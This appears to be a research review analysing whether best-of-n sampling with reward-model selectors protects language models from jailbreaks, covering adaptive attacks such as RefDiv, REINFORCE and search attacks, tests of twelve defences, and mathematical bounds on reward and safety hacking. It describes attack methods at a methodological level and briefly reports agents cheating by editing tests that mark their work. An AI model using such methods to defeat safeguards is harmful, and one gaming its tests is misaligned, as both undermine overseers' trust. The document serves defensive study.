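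Randomised smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee that no sufficiently small change to the image will alter the result. Best-of-n has no equivalent guarantee, since someone writing a jailbreak can change the whole prompt. The history of image classifiers shows that researchers repeatedly and wrongly concluded that a system was secure because they had failed to find a successful attack, though it doesn't prove that combining draws is useless.

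### From images to sampled text

In a language model, the randomness is in the response. Many automated jailbreaks ignore this and search for a prompt that makes one fixed opening likely, usually a sentence in which the model agrees to help. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this failed. A standard attack got Gemma 1.1 7B, a small Google model, to produce the chosen opening more than 60% of the time, but the model then completed the response harmlessly.

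Geisler and colleagues instead searched for the prompt x that maximises E[h(y)], where y is a response sampled from the model and h(y) is another model's rating of how harmful it is. If the ratings are accurate probabilities, this average is p, the chance that a response is harmful. The attack, which is the text equivalent of averaging over draws, samples a few responses, rates them, and changes the prompt to make the more harmful ones more likely and the less harmful ones less likely.

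They tested it on models from 2023 and 2024. It roughly doubled attack success on Llama 3 8B, and raised it from 2% to 50% on a version of Llama 3 with *circuit breakers*, a training method meant to disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. Later in 2025, Nasr and colleagues reached 100% against circuit breakers with a different attack. The test conditions may have differed, but an evaluation that stopped at 2% would have badly underestimated how often attacks could succeed.

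None of these tests included a selector. Since p^n rises with p, the best prompt against a single response is also the best against a system with a perfect selector, but it has to work almost every time to defeat that system reliably. With eight candidates, a prompt that works on half of single responses defeats the system 0.4% of the time. At p = 0.9 the figure is 43%, and at p = 0.99 it is 92%. Athalye and colleagues' attack met the same kind of requirement in the ten-out-of-ten test for images. Experiments would have to show whether attacks on text can do so too. If the selector makes mistakes, an attacker can also succeed with a lower p by eliciting harmful responses that the selector rates as safe.

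### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences fall into four groups:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from other text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds an optimised safety instruction.
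- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate classifiers that look for attacks.
- **Hidden checks.** Data Sentinel tests whether a piece of text stops a model from repeating a secret key. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and looks for repeated actions, which suggest that outside text is giving the orders.

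For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. All the attacks repeat the same cycle of proposing a prompt, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them. The gradient attack uses the model's internals to choose changes to the prompt. The reinforcement learning attack trains another language model to write better attacks. The search attack has a language model rewrite the most promising attempts, up to 800 times. The researchers also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

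The published attack success rates for most of the twelve defences were near zero. MetaSecAlign's was 2%, but the search attack succeeded against it 96% of the time. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the reinforcement learning attack redirected the model to the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. The same attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against StruQ.

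Nasr and colleagues tested the other defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against models that use tools such as email. The table compares AgentDojo's standard fixed attack with the search attack. The researchers measured the fixed-attack figures themselves rather than using the rates the developers first published.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
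|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. So a developer who tested any of these defences on GPT-5 Mini with only the fixed attack would have measured a perfect score and learned nothing about the defence.

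The human competitors did better still. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the humans and the search attack attempted, whereas the search attack succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans, because many people attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

None of the twelve defences selects among candidate responses, so the study applies to best-of-n only by analogy. The prompting and training defences produce one response, the filters accept or reject text, and MELON runs the model twice only to compare its actions. The filters are the closest parallel because constrained best-of-n also relies on a classifier. However, these four filters check the text a model reads for malicious instructions, while a best-of-n selector judges the response, which the attacker controls less directly. The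 search attack also received each filter's verdict and confidence score, which a real system could hide.

### The defenders' reply

Supporters of selection can accept that a determined expert will eventually break it and still argue that it is worth having. If an attack takes a thousand attempts instead of ten, the company has more time to notice and suspend the attacker's account, and some attackers will give up.

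Athalye and colleagues reject a simple version of this argument, saying that a defence isn't more robust just because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues also give no credit to a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day. But they accept that security can rest on an attack needing enough computation, as in cryptography. They also say they weren't trying to measure how hard each defence was to break.

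Their data still give some indication of how much a defence hinders an attacker. Without a defence, the search attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro needed a median of 13 queries to find its first success. PIGuard raised this to 46 and MELON to 20. These medians leave out scenarios in which the attack never succeeded, so they understate the added difficulty, but 46 queries is very few for an automated attacker. The competition results are less consistent. In one scenario, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its reasoning mode on, from 11.1% to 0.4%. In another, submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), perhaps because participants put in different amounts of effort.

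Best-of-n could in theory increase the number of queries an attacker needs much further. Suppose a prompt works on 20% of single responses, the system draws eight candidates, and the selector always picks a harmless one if there is one. The attacker would see a harmful response about once in 390,000 queries. The attack would be slow, and the attacker would get almost no feedback about which changes to the prompt were helping. An attacker with a copy of the same model could avoid this by studying its single responses privately, so the protection is weakest for models with public weights.

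Limiting what attackers know is a related defence. In the image studies, the attackers had the classifier's weights, but the user of a commercial chatbot sees only its replies. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge earlier evidence that randomness helps against attackers who can only send queries. Keeping the design secret may help less. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without being designed for it, and 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked.

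Any estimate of how much computation an attack needs may also be out of date once someone finds a more efficient method. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one step of improving a prompt can take up to about 100 times as much computation as sampling another response. By improving the prompt less and sampling more, an attacker could cut the total computation by a similar factor. Once one person has found a working prompt, others can copy it without repeating the search.

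Finally, supporters can present selection as one layer among several. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, though they got past combinations of filters. If two layers each let through 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 1% get through both. But an adaptive attacker looks for prompts on which both fail, so the real figure could be much higher. Extra layers can also make a system less useful. With PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it.

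### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree about how high an attacker can push p. Supporters expect that a model trained to refuse will still refuse in some of its n responses. Critics expect that an attacker who optimises over the whole distribution can make refusals very rare. The attack in *Less Diverse, Less Safe* works towards this by making the candidates more alike.

They also disagree about whether a selector can keep recognising harm once attackers write prompts to fool it. Repeated attempts weaken the defence less if the operator can limit them and if a prompt that fails once is unlikely to succeed later.

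The remaining disagreement is about how best to use computation. Instead of generating extra candidates, a developer could use the computation for training or for a stronger filter on a single response. The image research gives critics some support, since the only two defences Athalye and colleagues couldn't break relied on training.

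## Whether an attacked prompt leaves a safe candidate to choose

The formula p^n gives the probability that every candidate is unsafe for one prompt. Benchmarks report an average over many prompts, and using that average as p makes best-of-n look safer than it is. Suppose an attack always works on 30% of harmful requests and never works on the rest. A single response is unsafe 30% of the time, and with p = 0.3 and n = 8 the formula gives about one failure in 15,000 requests. The true failure rate is 30% for every n, because the candidates for each request are either all unsafe or all safe, and even a perfect selector cannot change the result.

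### Failure rates when p varies

Smaller differences in p between prompts have the same effect to a lesser degree. For n above 1, the curve of p^n bends upwards as p rises, so by Jensen's inequality the average of p^n over a set of prompts is at least the nth power of the average p. The two are equal only if p is the same for every prompt.

The size of the error depends on how p is spread out. A convenient model is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and a density proportional to p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1). Its average is α/(α + β). A small α puts many prompts near p = 0, and a small β puts many near p = 1. With a perfect selector, the failure rate of the system is the average of p^n:

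E[p^n] = ∫ p^(n+α−1) (1−p)^(β−1) dp ÷ ∫ p^(α−1) (1−p)^(β−1) dp

Both integrals run from 0 to 1 and are standard Beta functions, and their ratio simplifies to a product of n fractions:

E[p^n] = α/(α+β) × (α+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (α+n−1)/(α+β+n−1)

Each fraction is the probability that the next candidate is unsafe, given that all the earlier ones were. The fractions grow because a run of unsafe candidates is evidence that the prompt has a high p. With α = β = 1/2, p averages 0.5 but is near 0 or 1 for many prompts. The first candidate is unsafe with probability 1/2, the second with probability 3/4 if the first was, and the eighth with probability 15/16 if the first seven were. Multiplying the eight fractions gives a failure rate of 0.196. If p were 0.5 for every prompt, the failure rate would be 0.004.

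For large n, the failure rate is roughly a constant times n^(−β). With β = 1/2, the defender has to quadruple n to halve the failure rate, and needs about 3,200 candidates to get it down to 1%. If p were always 0.5, seven candidates would be enough. The benefit of extra candidates therefore depends mainly on the prompts for which the attack almost always works, which β describes, and much less on the average p.

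Attackers face the reverse problem, since their progress over repeated attempts depends on the prompts that almost never work. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes one case, jailbreaks of Llama 3 8B, in which there were no such prompts and the attack improved faster than any power law.

### How much p varies under attack

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured this variation to predict what attackers gain from repeated attempts (N in the title is the number of attempts the attacker makes). They made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests with three attacks, and fitted a Beta distribution to the success rates. The attacks were ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that makes a target comply when added to a request; Jailbreak-R1, a reasoning model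 trained to rewrite requests; and text augmentation, which randomly scrambles letters and capitals.

The researchers didn't test a selector, but their fitted parameters and the formula above show how often all eight candidates would be harmful. The table compares this with the estimate based on the average alone.

| Attack and target | One response harmful | All eight harmful, if p never varied | All eight harmful, with the fitted distribution |
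|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | 27% | 0.003% | 10% |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini | 20% | 0.0003% | 0.2% |
| Text augmentation, GPT-4.1-mini | 15% | 0.00002% | 0.5% |
| ADV-LLM, Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 4.7% | 27% |

On GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM and Jailbreak-R1 have similar success rates against a single response, but ADV-LLM would leave no safe candidate about fifty times as often. ADV-LLM tends to work either almost always or almost never on a given request, whereas Jailbreak-R1 has a moderate chance of working on many requests. Going from 8 to 16 candidates would reduce ADV-LLM's rate of leaving no safe candidate only from 10% to 8%, but would reduce Jailbreak-R1's rate by a factor of about nine.

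These estimates are rough and probably too low, because Feng and colleagues generated a new attack prompt for each attempt, so their success rate for a request averages over many wordings. A defender draws all n candidates from one wording, and p varies more between wordings than these averages do. The shape of the distribution is also uncertain near p = 1, where it matters most for selection. The Beta model passed a statistical check in nine of twelve combinations of attack, target and grader, including the four in the table. Feng and colleagues suggest that the other three failed because they had too many requests near 0 or 1. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an attack that combines several techniques. Some requests succeeded on nearly every draw and many others rarely did, and a single Beta distribution couldn't represent both groups.

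Other evidence shows that mixed pools are common. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a model switches between refusing and complying when only the random seed changes, and found an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Among 454 prompt-model pairs that produced at least one compliant response, the median number of queries an attacker would expect to need was two, which corresponds to p = 0.5. With eight candidates, a perfect selector would nearly always stop such a prompt. However, some of this variation may come from grader error. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the extra successes they found by resampling were real or came partly from incoherent responses that the grader wrongly counted as harmful.

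Variation in p could also explain why 32 candidates only cut the success rate of Qiu and colleagues' prefilling attack from 89.7% to 58.2%. A Beta distribution with α = 1.3 and β = 0.15 has almost the same starting rate and predicts 58.4% for 32 candidates with a perfect selector. A better selector might therefore not have helped, although selector errors could also have produced the 58.2% figure.

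### An attack on the candidate pool

The distributions above come from attacks that weren't aimed at a candidate pool. An attacker who knows about the pool will look for a wording with a very high p. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.95 roughly triples the attacker's chance of success against a single response. Against eight candidates and a perfect selector, the same increase raises the chance of success from 0.00007 to 0.66, a factor of about ten thousand.

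Some evidence suggests that attacks can change the whole distribution of p. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found that the success rate of harmful requests grew slowly (polynomially) with the number of samples when the requests were sent without an attack, and exponentially when adversarial text was injected. One explanation is that the injected text raised p on the requests where it had been close to zero. Selection, though, depends mainly on whether an attack can push p close to one.

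*Less Diverse, Less Safe*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, contains the most direct test. Its attack, which Nahin and colleagues call RefDiv, is a genetic search. It starts with many rewordings of a harmful request and has the target model write a pool of candidate responses for each. It keeps the rewordings that score best, then combines and alters them to produce the next round.

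The score changes during the search. At first it favours prompts whose candidates resemble the start of a compliant answer. Later it favours prompts whose candidates have low *token entropy*, defined as

H = −Σ f_i log f_i

where f_i is the share of the pool's tokens that are token i. Entropy is low when the candidates keep using the same few words. The first phase is necessary because eight identical refusals also have low entropy, so a search for low entropy alone could end with a prompt that the model always refuses.

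The attacker in this test can run the target model and knows how the system selects, but can't see the reward model's scores. Nahin and colleagues withheld the scores because they thought optimising against them would make the attack too easy. RefDiv therefore targets only the pool, and an attack on both the pool and the selector would probably do better.

The researchers used 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. The main selector was PairRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, including judgements about harm. They compared RefDiv with AutoDAN, an earlier genetic search for prompts that elicit a compliant opening, which does not account for selection. The table shows success rates for both attacks with 2, 8 and 16 candidates.

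| Target | AutoDAN, n = 2 / 8 / 16 | RefDiv, n = 2 / 8 / 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 99.8% / 99.6% / 99.7% | 99.6% / 99.5% / 99.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.9% / 97.3% / 97.6% | 97.4% / 97.6% / 97.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.6% / 36.8% / 36.5% | 35.7% / 46.5% / 47.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 70.3% / 74.9% / 72.4% | 90.5% / 92.6% / 93.6% |

These rates may be too high. An attack counted as successful if the returned response contained no phrase from a list of common refusals, so a harmless or incoherent answer without those phrases would count as a jailbreak. The rates aren't directly comparable with those from studies that used a model to grade harm.

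Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B failed almost every time, even against AutoDAN, so selection gave them essentially no protection. The results for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B are more informative. AutoDAN's success rate on them barely changed as n rose from 2 to 16. This could happen with a perfect selector if every pool were entirely safe or entirely unsafe. It could also happen if the pools were mixed and the selector chose without regard to safety, in which case the failure rate would equal the average p at every n.

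### What changing the reward model reveals

Results with other selectors help distinguish between these explanations. Nahin and colleagues repeated the test at n = 8 with two more reward models. OpenAssistant's deberta-v3-large-v2 was trained on data that included human judgements about safety. ToxiGuardRail is a small classifier trained to separate harmful from harmless text.

| Reward model | Llama 3.1 8B, AutoDAN | Llama 3.1 8B, RefDiv | Gemma 3 27B, AutoDAN | Gemma 3 27B, RefDiv |
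|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | 36.8% | 46.5% | 74.9% | 92.6% |
| deberta-v3-large-v2 | 17.0% | 27.0% | 64.0% | 86.8% |
| ToxiGuardRail | 20.1% | 30.1% | 84.8% | 95.6% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, replacing PairRM with the OpenAssistant model cut AutoDAN's success rate from 36.8% to 17.0%. AutoDAN doesn't adapt to the selector, so it presumably found similar prompts in both runs. If so, in at least 19.8% of the pools, the OpenAssistant model selected a refusal where PairRM selected a compliant answer. That would mean more than half of PairRM's failures against AutoDAN came from pools that still contained a refusal.

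The same reasoning applies to RefDiv, which also has no access to the reward model. Its success fell from 46.5% to 27.0%, so at least two-fifths of PairRM's failures came from mixed pools. In many of RefDiv's successes on Llama, the pool still contained a safe candidate, even though the attack is meant to work by removing the variety that selection needs.

The better reward model did not solve the problem. On Llama 3.1 8B, RefDiv succeeded about ten percentage points more often than AutoDAN with each of the three reward models. An attack that changes the pool without targeting the reward model should produce a steady difference like this. AutoDAN succeeded less often when the OpenAssistant model replaced PairRM, and RefDiv's advantage made up about half of that drop. On Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, both attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time with every reward model, so even those trained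 on safety data almost never returned a refusal. Either the pools contained almost no refusals, or all three reward models rarely chose the ones that were there.

A selector trained specifically on harmful text wasn't always the safest choice. On Gemma 3 27B, AutoDAN did better against ToxiGuardRail than against PairRM.

### What the experiment leaves open

In the Llama row of the first table, RefDiv's success rose from 35.7% at n = 2 to 46.5% at n = 8. This isn't clear evidence that more candidates made the system less safe, because increasing n also helps the attack. RefDiv scores each prompt by the entropy of its candidate pool, and two responses give a much noisier estimate of entropy than eight. The attacker at n = 8 also sees four times as much text for every prompt it tries. To separate the two effects, researchers could run the search with 16 candidates and test the resulting prompts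 on systems with different values of n. The further rise to 47.3% at n = 16 is well within the margin of error, which is about four points with 520 requests.

A more serious gap is that Nahin and colleagues did not test n = 1. They describe reliance on diverse candidates as a new weakness of methods such as best-of-n. Showing this would require comparing best-of-n with a single response from the same model under an equally strong attack. Without that comparison, the 46.5% on Llama 3.1 8B could be worse than the single-response result, about the same, or much better. The experiment shows only that best-of-n with these selectors is easy to break on most of the models tested.

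It's also unclear whether low diversity causes the failures. Eight different harmful answers are as bad as eight copies of one, so variety helps only when some of the responses are safe. A prompt that makes the model comply confidently would tend to produce similar openings and so reduce entropy, even if the attacker never tried to reduce it.

Nahin and colleagues support their interpretation with two findings. Successful attacks had on average 2.2% to 5.1% lower entropy than the starting prompts, depending on the model. Entropy and attack success were also strongly negatively correlated, with coefficients from −0.61 to −0.84. However, the search is designed to lower entropy, and its success rate rises as it proceeds, so the two would be correlated whether or not one caused the other.

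AutoDAN's results count against the idea that low entropy is necessary for an attack to succeed. Its candidates had roughly constant entropy throughout the search, yet it succeeded more than 97% of the time on Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. Many of the prompts RefDiv developed against best-of-n also succeeded against a tree search, and some succeeded against commercial models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This suggests that RefDiv's search finds prompts that produce compliance generally, and not just prompts that exploit selection.

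Low entropy may partly explain RefDiv's advantage over AutoDAN on Llama and Gemma. But unlike AutoDAN, RefDiv also learns from several sampled responses. Geisler and colleagues' attack does too, and it beat fixed-opening attacks without any entropy term. Nahin and colleagues varied how quickly RefDiv's search moves from seeking compliance to lowering entropy, with little effect on success. All three versions included both phases, so the comparison doesn't isolate either one. A clearer test would give RefDiv and an attack that directly maximises p the same number of samples. If they did equally well, the entropy term would be unnecessary.

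If a lack of variety causes the failures, almost any method of making candidates more different should help the defender, but if a high p causes them, varied wording is useless unless some of the new candidates are refusals.

### More varied candidates

Nahin and colleagues tried to increase diversity by raising n and found that it didn't help. But raising n only draws more samples from the same distribution, which leaves p unchanged. A defender could instead draw candidates from a different distribution.

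The simplest change is a higher temperature, which makes unlikely responses more likely. Suppose a model has only two possible openings, and an attack has raised the probability of the compliant one to 0.95 at T = 1. At T = 2 it falls to 0.81, and the chance that all eight candidates are unsafe falls from 0.66 to 0.19. But a higher temperature also makes compliance more likely on prompts that the model usually refuses, which is why *The Instability of Safety* recommends temperature 0 for safety-critical uses. A defender who follows that advice loses most of the benefit of selection, which needs some randomness. The attacker could also repeat the search at the higher temperature.

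Drawing candidates from several models is more promising. If each of n models supplies one candidate, and model i's candidate is unsafe with probability p_i, a perfect selector fails with probability p1 × p2 × … × pn. Suppose a prompt gives p = 0.99 on one model and p = 0.5 on another. Eight candidates from the first model are all unsafe 92% of the time, but four from each are all unsafe only 6% of the time. Using only the second model would be better still, at 0.4%, but the defender doesn't know in advance which model a given prompt will work against, and mixing them reduces the risk of relying on the wrong one.

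Combining candidates from different models gives little protection if the same prompts defeat every model. RefDiv's prompts transferred only partly between models. OpenAI's o3-mini was the most resistant of the commercial models. The most transferable set of prompts, taken from those that had succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, worked on it only 34% of the time. But the attacker hadn't optimised those prompts against o3-mini. An attacker who knew that the pool combined two models could search for prompts that work on both.

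Experiments on *multi-agent debate* provide some evidence about mixing models. In a debate, several models answer a prompt, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds, and a judge then picks the final response. *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two sets of harmful prompts, without optimising them against the system.

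In Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, debate between copies of the same model increased attack success compared with a single answer at every size except the largest. When one model repeatedly revised its own answer, about twice as many answers changed from safe to harmful as from harmful to safe. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model first explains its refusal, then answers the question when asked to improve the response.

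The tree search that Nahin and colleagues tested creates new candidates by criticising and rewriting earlier ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, RefDiv succeeded 96.7% of the time against this tree search and 46.5% of the time against best-of-8. Revision may also explain at least part of this gap, but the two systems choose their final responses differently as well. Best-of-n avoids any harm from revision because it generates each candidate independently.

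Mixing different models produced better results. Yang and colleagues tested various combinations of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The attack success rate was usually close to that of the safest model in the group, and the pair of Qwen and Llama had a lower rate than either model alone. Llama was the safest model overall, but on some prompts it gave a harmful answer while another model gave a safe one. A mixed pool needs models that fail on partly different prompts, as these did. A best-of-n system could use the safe answers without any debate if its selector recognised them.

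A defender with only one model could vary the system prompt, the developer's instructions that the model receives before the user's message. In an early experiment with ChatGPT and Vicuna 13B, *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* (2023) compared seven versions of a defensive prompt, with different examples or wording. Their attack success rates were similar, so the exact wording made little difference on average. Selection, however, depends on whether the versions fail on the same requests. If each version fails on 10% of requests, all seven fail together on 10% when those requests are always the same, but on only one in ten million when the failures are independent.

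Another option is to alter the user's message. Some attacks rely on an exact string of characters, and *SmoothLLM* usually stops them by changing a few characters at random. A best-of-n system could draw each candidate from a differently altered copy, which would lower p for attacks of this kind. It would probably do less against RefDiv, whose prompts read like ordinary text, because a capable language model can usually understand a normal sentence with several typing errors. When Nahin and colleagues pooled the prompts from four attacks and removed the 10% that looked least like natural language, none of the 1,040 RefDiv prompts were removed.

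## Whether the selector recognises the safe candidate

A safe candidate helps only if the selector returns it. When RefDiv attacked Llama 3.1 8B with the reward model PairRM as the selector, at least two-fifths of the failures came from pools that still contained a refusal. Selector errors can also become more common as n grows, even without an attacker, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a candidate that the selector scores far too highly.

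### Why the highest score is usually too high

A reward model only estimates quality, so its scores contain error. A candidate can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and usually both contribute. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has typically overestimated the item's value and pays too much.

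The overestimate grows with n. Suppose quality and error vary independently, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 candidates has an expected score 2.5 above average, of which 1.25 is real quality and 1.25 is error. With 256 candidates, each rises to about 2.0. The growth is slow because the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution is at most √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) uses in its analysis.

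In this example, the returned response keeps improving as n grows, although its quality rises by less than its score does. Reward overoptimisation, in which true quality falls, requires scoring errors that are more extreme than the differences in quality. Suppose one response in 1,000 is worthless but gets the maximum score. A pool of eight has a 0.8% chance of containing such a response, which hardly affects average quality. A pool of 512 has a 40% chance, and the selector chooses the worthless response whenever it appears.

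### How far selection moves the output

A short formula limits how much best-of-n can change what a model produces, however good or bad the selector. For a given prompt, let u be a response's win rate against fresh draws from the same model. If responses never tie, a single draw is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a density of n × u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the change as the average, over the responses the system returns, of the logarithm of this density:

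KL = ∫ n u^(n−1) log(n u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n−1)/n

The integral runs from 0 to 1. Ties between scores make the change smaller, so in general the formula is an upper bound. For n = 16 it gives 2.773 − 0.938, or 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A typical returned response is about six times (e^1.84) as likely as it would be without selection. For n = 256 the bound is only 4.55 nats.

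For safety, the extremes matter more than the average change that the KL divergence measures, which is small compared with what training can do to a model. The density reaches n at u = 1, so the responses that the selector scores highest become up to n times as likely. If a model writes a certain kind of harmful response 1% of the time and the selector always ranks it first, best-of-16 returns it 15% of the time.

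### When more candidates make responses worse

Too many candidates can lower quality when the reward model is imperfect, according to four recent papers, but the papers differ on how serious this flaw is and how to fix it. Adam Block is an author of three of them, so the disagreement is mostly about which assumptions and measures are appropriate.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define ε² as the reward model's average squared error on the language model's ordinary responses. They compare the system's output with that of a hypothetical better model. Their *coverage* coefficient C is large if the better model often writes responses that the actual model rarely produces. They prove that, for any way of using the reward model's scores, there are cases in which the system's true reward is lower than the better model's by at least ¼ × √(C × ε²). With C =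 16 and ε = 0.1, the gap in those cases is at least 0.1, however many candidates the system samples.

Best-of-n can do as well as this limit allows only if the developer chooses n well and the better model never favours any response much more strongly than the actual model does. Once n passes a critical value, true reward falls. Huang and colleagues propose a method that also draws many candidates but limits how much the final choice can favour responses that the model seldom writes. They prove that its performance doesn't decline as n grows.

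Khalaf and colleagues find that, under mild conditions, the expected true reward follows one of four patterns as n increases: it rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls throughout. Because there is at most one turning point, a developer who has both reward-model scores and true quality ratings for a sample of responses can estimate the best n. The turning point may be different for an attacker's prompts.

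Yu and colleagues measured the decline with Llama 3.2 3B on three sets of reasoning problems, using up to 512 candidates. Their remedy, *caution*, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary responses. A large prediction error suggests that a response is unlike those the reward model can judge reliably, so the system subtracts a penalty from the response's score. They trained the network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

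| Problems | Reward model | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% / 71.5% | 82.6% / 81.1% | 81.3% / 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% / 8.5% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 13.6% / 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% / 1.7% | 18.5% / 11.0% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of difficult tasks, selecting strongly for a high reward model score removed almost every correct answer. Caution alone, which ignores the score and picks the most ordinary response, did better than any combination of the two. Yu and colleagues argue that Huang and colleagues' method is too conservative because it penalises all unusual responses equally, including good ones. None of their tests involved attacks. A jailbreak can make every candidate unusual, including refusals, so it's unclear whether caution would favour the safe ones.

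Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend best-of-n by judging it on win rate instead of average true reward. Win rate is the probability that people (or whatever defines true quality) would prefer the returned response to an ordinary one. They also measure the reward model's error by how often it ranks two responses in the wrong order, which is closer to how developers train it. By these measures, best-of-n is optimal with a well-chosen n, though it still gets worse if n is too large. Huang and colleagues' method can be arbitrarily worse, by the same measures, than a new alternative that Sriraman and Block propose.

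Win rate can be a misleading measure of safety. A response that is slightly worse than usual and one that explains how to make a weapon each count as one loss, so a system could win nearly all its comparisons and still fail disastrously on the rest. If each response is simply safe or unsafe, however, the two measures agree up to a constant factor, and Sriraman and Block point out that Huang and colleagues had already found that well-tuned best-of-n is optimal in this case. The theoretical dispute therefore matters less for a pure safety score than for one that mixes safety with helpfulness.

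Selection doesn't always produce these errors. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether a selector that picks an agent's actions favours cheating, such as editing the tests that mark its work. A judge model checked 2,300 attempts, all successful, and found cheating in 17. The rate was 0.7% with selection and 0.9% without it. No attacker was involved.

### Safety hacking

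These papers study a single score, but constrained best-of-n uses two learned models, a safety filter and a reward model. Wachi and colleagues show how their errors can combine. In the first stage, *contamination*, the filter passes some unsafe responses. In the second, *amplification*, the reward model ranks one of them above the safe responses that also passed. The filter's error rate determines contamination, while amplification depends on which responses get the very highest rewards.

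To state this precisely, let A be the set of safe responses that pass the filter and B the set of unsafe responses that pass. For any reward level t, define two probabilities for a single draw y:

Ψ_A(t) = P(y is in A and its reward exceeds t)

Ψ_B(t) = P(y is in B and its reward exceeds t)

Wachi and colleagues call these *joint tails*, because each combines the chance of getting that kind of response with the chance that it scores very highly. If no safe candidate exceeds t and at least one unsafe candidate does, the system returns an unsafe response. This gives a lower bound on the probability of safety hacking:

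P(safety hacking) ≥ (1 − Ψ_A(t))^n − (1 − Ψ_A(t) − Ψ_B(t))^n

The first term is the probability that no safe candidate exceeds t, and the second is the probability that no passing candidate, safe or unsafe, exceeds t. Their difference is the probability that only unsafe candidates exceed t.

The bound holds for every t, so one can raise t as n grows. Safety hacking becomes certain in the limit if some sequence of levels t_n satisfies

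n × Ψ_A(t_n) → 0 and n × Ψ_B(t_n) → ∞

As n grows, there is a rising score threshold such that almost no pool contains a safe candidate above it, while the expected number of unsafe candidates above it grows without limit. This happens when the highest-scoring unsafe responses outscore the highest-scoring safe ones, even if unsafe responses are rare overall.

In the simplest case, no safe response can score above a certain threshold. Suppose that 1% of all draws are unsafe, pass the filter and score above that threshold. The system returns an unsafe response whenever the pool contains one of these draws, so the probability of an unsafe response is at least 1 − 0.99^n. At typical pool sizes this lower bound is already well above the 1% for a single draw, at 0.08 for n = 8 and 0.15 for n = 16. It rises to 0.63 for n = 100 and 0.99 for n = 500.

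Safety hacking can happen even when the two models are accurate on average. Wachi and colleagues construct an example in which the unsafe responses that pass have total probability ε and both models have an average error proportional to √ε, which can be arbitrarily small. About (1/ε) × log(1/δ) candidates are enough for safety hacking to occur with probability 1 − δ. If ε is 0.001, the filter is right on 99.9% of draws, yet 3,000 candidates would give an unsafe response 95% of the time. With 16 candidates, this falls to 1.6%, so rare errors of this kind matter mainly for systems that draw very many candidates.

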